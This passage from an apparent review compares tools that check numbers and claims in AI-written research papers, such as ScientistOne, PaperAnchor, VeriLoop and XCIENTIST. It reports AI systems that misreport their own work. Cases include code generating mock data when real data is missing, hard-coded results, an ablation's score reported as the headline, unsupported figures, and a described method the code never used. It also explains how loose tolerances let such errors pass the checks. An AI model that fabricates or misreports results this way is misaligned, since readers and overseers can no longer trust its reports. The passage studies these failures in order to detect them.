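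When a number isn't in any file, such as a percentage based on two counts, the model writes a formula and a short explanation, and the program calculates the value when it builds the paper. For the invented image classifier, the formula would be 100 × 6,987 / 8,000. An appendix lists these formulas, so calculated values don't cause the false alarms they caused in the rule-based checkers described earlier.

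If a number is missing, the model must write "[unknown]", and the program aborts the whole run when it finds this placeholder. In a finished paper, a reader can click from a number to its formula, then to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced the file.

The program compares the number with its label, but not with the surrounding sentence. If the model linked 89.1% to the abandoned variant's cell but called it the new method's accuracy, the program would accept the link. A reader who clicked on the link could see the mistake.

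Ifargan and colleagues checked by hand many papers that the system wrote before they added the links. The results don't measure how well linking works, but they show which errors it wouldn't prevent. In ten papers for which the system chose its own question, every table matched the analysis, but two of them still had serious errors. One drew conclusions that its analysis didn't support, and the other used a faulty analysis.

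The researchers also asked the system to repeat a published comparison of several prediction models. It failed in nine of ten runs on the full task, but in only one or two of ten when they asked it to compare fewer models. The links in a failed paper would have led the reader from a correctly copied number to the faulty code.

### How ScientistOne checks its claims

ScientistOne, the system by Meng and colleagues whose headline scores all matched when they reran its solutions, tags its claims before it writes any finished text:

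1. A language model reads the experiment log, scores, code and literature notes, and writes an outline of the paper. It tags every factual claim with a source, such as a line of the log.
2. A program checks the tags. The headline score must match the score of the best run, and every file named in a tag must exist. Scores for rival methods must come from the literature notes or carry the label "estimated".
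3. A language model looks for problems that fixed rules can't catch, including contradictions, exaggeration and unfair comparisons.
4. A language model rewrites the outline and drops or softens unsupported claims. The system goes through steps 2 to 4 at most twice, and it stops without producing a paper if too few claims have support.
5. A language model writes the paper section by section and tags each sentence that contains a number or a citation.
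6. A program called the Claim Verifier compares the draft with the tagged sources, and a language model corrects or deletes the sentences that fail.

The last step also removes the tags, so a reader of the finished paper can't follow them as in data-to-paper.

The verifier looks for each number in the cited line of the log and in the three lines before and after it. It converts between fractions and percentages and between seconds and milliseconds, and accepts any logged value within 5% of the number in the paper.

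Meng and colleagues call the share of numerical claims that pass this test the claim provenance rate. In 15 papers, the verifier extracted 639 numerical claims and passed 627, or 98.1%. Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors, such as treating the 80 in "80GB GPU" or the −1 in the subscript k−1 as a result. The researchers read all 12 cases and found at most two to four real mismatches. Counting only those as failures would raise the rate to about 99%.

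That figure is weak evidence that the numbers are exact, because the verifier's 5% margin is wide. A paper can report 90.0 when the log has 87. For an accuracy of 87.3%, correct rounding allows a difference of 0.05 points, while the verifier allows about 4.4, which is more than the gap between many competing methods in machine learning. The abandoned variant's 89.1% would pass as the new method's result even if the tag pointed to the correct line, which holds 87.3%. The extra lines make this worse when a log lists one method per line, because the verifier can then match the number to any of seven methods.

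The rate also depends on whether the researchers measured it before or after the system corrected the draft. The verifier is part of that system, so a rate measured after the corrections would almost inevitably be high.

In ScientistOne, headline scores must match the best run, so they are better protected than other numbers. The AI Scientist v2 had no such rule. Its writing model received summaries of every stage of the search and reported an ablation's score of 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79. ScientistOne's writing model also receives ablation results, but step 2 would reject 25.39 as the headline score. Elsewhere in the paper, the same error could pass, because a tag could point to the ablation and the verifier would find a perfect match without checking whether it was the right run.

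The verifier checks claims about methods less strictly, by looking for overlap in wording between the claim and the cited part of the log. One ScientistOne paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by a language model, but the submitted code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

### Recomputing the number at each edit

PaperAnchor, by Nguyen and Bagci, has a much stricter test. Whenever the writing agent adds or changes a number, it must write a recipe, a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from raw data. For the image classifier, the recipe might read the 8,000 predictions, count the correct ones and divide by 8,000. A program reruns the recipe and accepts the number only if the result rounds to it. If the recipe gives 87, the agent can't write 90.0. The rule-based checker applies the same rule to stored values. The recipe can't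 contain the printed number as a constant, or take its data from prose notes or from files that have changed since the writing began.

In the sample of 300 numbers described earlier, looking up stored values caught one of 13 errors. Rerunning the recipes caught 12, with about as many false alarms (24 of 193 correct numbers, compared with 22 for the lookup). People then recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors. Rerunning the recipes had caught 14 of these. The recipes for the other two calculated a slightly different quantity. One paper reported 14 data series when there were 12, because the recipe counted two variants as separate series.

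Nguyen and Bagci also tested how the check should run. They planted up to six wrong numbers in each of 24 papers and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 revise them:

| How the check ran | Wrong numbers left per paper |
|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 |
| The agent could run the check if it chose to | 2.96 |
| A larger model audited the paper at the end | 0.12 |
| The check ran after every edit and reported failures | 0 |
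| The check blocked any edit that failed | 0 |

The perfect scores are not very surprising. Every planted error already had a correct recipe, so an automatic check was bound to find it. The agent could still have changed the recipe to fit the wrong number, but it never did, even when its instructions said not to weaken the paper's headline results. The study doesn't show whether an agent would write an honest recipe in the first place if the true result were disappointing.

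Having to write recipes also led agents to add fewer new numbers during the revision. They added between 10 and 13 per paper, compared with about 31 for agents without this rule.

### VeriLoop's rules for numbers and code

VeriLoop, by Yang and colleagues, uses a looser test for numbers but also inspects the code. Its tracer looks for each number in the logs and checks its sign and units. It accepts 65.0% for a logged 0.65, but it flags a reported gain of 0.012 if the log holds −0.012. It also requires a mean and its standard deviation, or the two ends of a confidence interval, to appear on the same line of the log. This prevents a paper from combining one run's mean with another run's standard deviation, unless a single line happens to hold both values.

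A second program reads the scripts without running them. It looks for six patterns:

- a result typed directly into a print statement
- a list of constants stored as if they were measurements
- code that generates random or mock data when the real data is missing
- code that chooses the best model by its test results
- a function for calculating a metric that the script never calls
- a ranking that settles ties in the method's favour

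The third pattern is behind many of the simulated results described earlier.

VeriLoop can also insert values from the logs directly into the paper's tables, so no model has to copy them. Yang and colleagues used it for three studies of their own, with 115 training runs in total, and traced all 416 decimal numbers in the resulting papers to the logs. This is weak evidence that the tracer finds errors, since VeriLoop had filled in the tables of at least one of those papers from the same logs.

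They tested the checks on 16 frozen projects, nine sound and seven defective. Language models also audited the projects, three times each, and the table gives their majority verdicts.

| Auditor | Defective projects blocked (of 7) | Sound projects blocked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLoop's fixed rules | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| Codex | 7 | 0 |
| Fixed rules and Codex combined | 7 | 2 |

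The fixed rules deserve credit for only four of their five catches, and the researchers had planted those four defects. The rules also blocked the report with the incorrect sales total of 720.591, but they blocked it again after the researchers corrected the total, because the tracer didn't recognise 28 other values given in different units. The only other defect that had arisen naturally was the script that divided by the wrong sample size, which the rules missed and Claude Sonnet missed in all three audits.

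Yang and colleagues also finished the rules while looking at these projects, which may have improved the result. The rules' recall on new work is unknown because the 18 later reports described earlier were all clean. The code patterns raised no false alarms on those reports.

On the 16 projects, Codex did better alone than with the rules. The rules cost nothing to run and take milliseconds, so they are mainly useful as a first filter.

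The best evidence that the tracer finds real problems comes from papers written by another system, AI-Researcher. Its developers had published seven example papers with their logs, and VeriLoop could not trace 32 of the 184 decimal numbers in them. Seven of the 32 were harmless, such as settings, but the other 25 were results that the published logs didn't support. One paper gave recall figures of up to 0.1226 for a recommendation system, while the highest comparable value in its 12 logs was 0.0693. Another gave two final training losses, although all five of its log files were empty. These are absent numbers, as defined above, and some may come from runs whose logs the developers didn't publish.

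### From numbers to whole claims

A paper can report a correct number but misdescribe the method behind it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that also links each idea to the literature behind it and the code that tested it. For each idea, it writes a contract that lists the required baseline, comparisons and output files. Some agents do the work, and others inspect the output before the project moves on.

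In one project, the system was supposed to improve a traffic-forecasting model by adding corrections to its predictions, but the first version replaced the model instead. Even if every accuracy figure from that version had been traceable to its record, the figures would not have shown whether adding corrections improved the original model, which was what the plan set out to test. Later versions restored the original model and changed only the corrections.

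Wang and colleagues use the term claim drift for an unresolved mismatch between a claim and its sources, code or experiments. Their audit measured

claim drift rate = (mismatched claims + unverifiable claims) / all claims checked

They calculated this rate for three projects and three kinds of link. It ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% for XCIENTIST and from 10% to 100% for three other systems. The name of the measure is misleading, because most of the claims it counts are unverifiable. Adding up the published counts separates the two:

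| System | Claims checked | Mismatched | Unverifiable | Mismatched after a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 4 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 16 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 23 |

A claim can appear more than once in these totals if it needed more than one kind of link. At first, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had about the same share of mismatched claims, just under 1%. XCIENTIST's advantage was that auditors could find the evidence for its claims. After GPT-6 Astra searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable claims, the share of mismatches was 1% for XCIENTIST and between 8% and 19% for the others.

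The wider search still depended on a language model's judgement. People reviewed 20 selected verdicts and changed six, all to "supported", usually because they found files that the automated audit had lacked. Each system also chose its own claims, and XCIENTIST made three times as many as any other. Wang and colleagues say they can't tell which part of the system caused the lower rates.

XCIENTIST's builders have built and tested it, but *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, from Argonne National Laboratory, only specifies a format that such systems could share. In this format, every claim is a separate record with its own identifier. A second record links the claim to its evidence and gives the evidence's exact location and the value found there. A third gives the verdict of the person or program that checked the claim.

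If a paper reports 87.4 but the metrics file for run 7 holds 84.7, the trace would show which draft introduced the claim, which file it cited and which version of the checker rejected it. ScientistOne would have missed this error because the two numbers are within its 5% tolerance.

Nothing in the trace can be overwritten, so if a later draft corrects the number, the old claim and the failed check remain visible. Private data can be hidden, but the trace still shows that it existed. The format also records rejected candidates and failed replications. None of the links described so far would reveal these, because they start from numbers in the paper.

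No one has tested whether this would help an auditor. The proposal suggests comparing how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims with and without a trace. It leaves open how much detail to record and acknowledges that a trace does not prevent fabrication.

### What a correct link leaves open

If the script for the image classifier hard-codes the accuracy as 0.873, data-to-paper would link the paper's 87.3% to that line, and ScientistOne's verifier would find a matching log entry. VeriLoop might detect the hard-coding. PaperAnchor would reject a recipe that contained the constant, but not one that counted correct answers in a file of mock predictions.

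Nguyen and Bagci tested PaperAnchor on research projects whose raw results existed before the writing agent started. In an AI scientist system, the agents that write the paper may have produced the raw data themselves shortly before writing it up. The rule against changed data files offers little protection in that case, because the check would treat that data as correct.

Other systems rely even more on what the agent writes about its own work. ScientistOne cites a log that its coding agent keeps during the experiments. The rule-based checker described earlier would not accept such notes as evidence. VeriLoop accepts a claim as supported only after seven checks. Some of these inspect files, including one that detects whether a log has changed. Others depend on what the agent declares, such as how many random seeds it used and whether it used test results to choose a model.

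A link also doesn't show whether the system reported the right run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most unsupported numbers had a match elsewhere in the agent's files, so a system that only requires every number to have a source would accept many of them. If the reported run was the best of twenty, a link wouldn't show that either.

Almost all the evidence for these systems comes from their developers, and few of the tests compare the same agent with and without links. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *Scientist Crew*, come closest to testing a whole paper-writing system this way. ScientistCrew is a team of 30 agents that uses PaperAnchor's recipes for every number and also keeps a list of claims that the data supports. Two people audited two of its papers and three by a single agent that had no such checks. They found no errors among the 260 numbers they checked in ScientistCrew's papers,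 and one among the 358 in the single agent's.

The single agent made so few number errors that recipes could hardly have reduced them. The studies were small and most had tidy result files, so larger projects might leave more room for improvement.

Most of the remaining errors were sentences that claimed too much. The auditors found five of these, three in ScientistCrew's papers. One abstract said that label noise "lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. ScientistCrew's own claim auditor had accepted the sentence because it was linked to a supported claim about logistic regression. The same auditor flagged the sentence when it read the finished paper without the list of claims.

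Nguyen and Bagci then required the list to include what the study had not tested. With that rule, the auditor caught four of the five sentences, up from three. They wrote the rule after reading the human auditors' findings, so they would need to test it on new papers to know whether it works.
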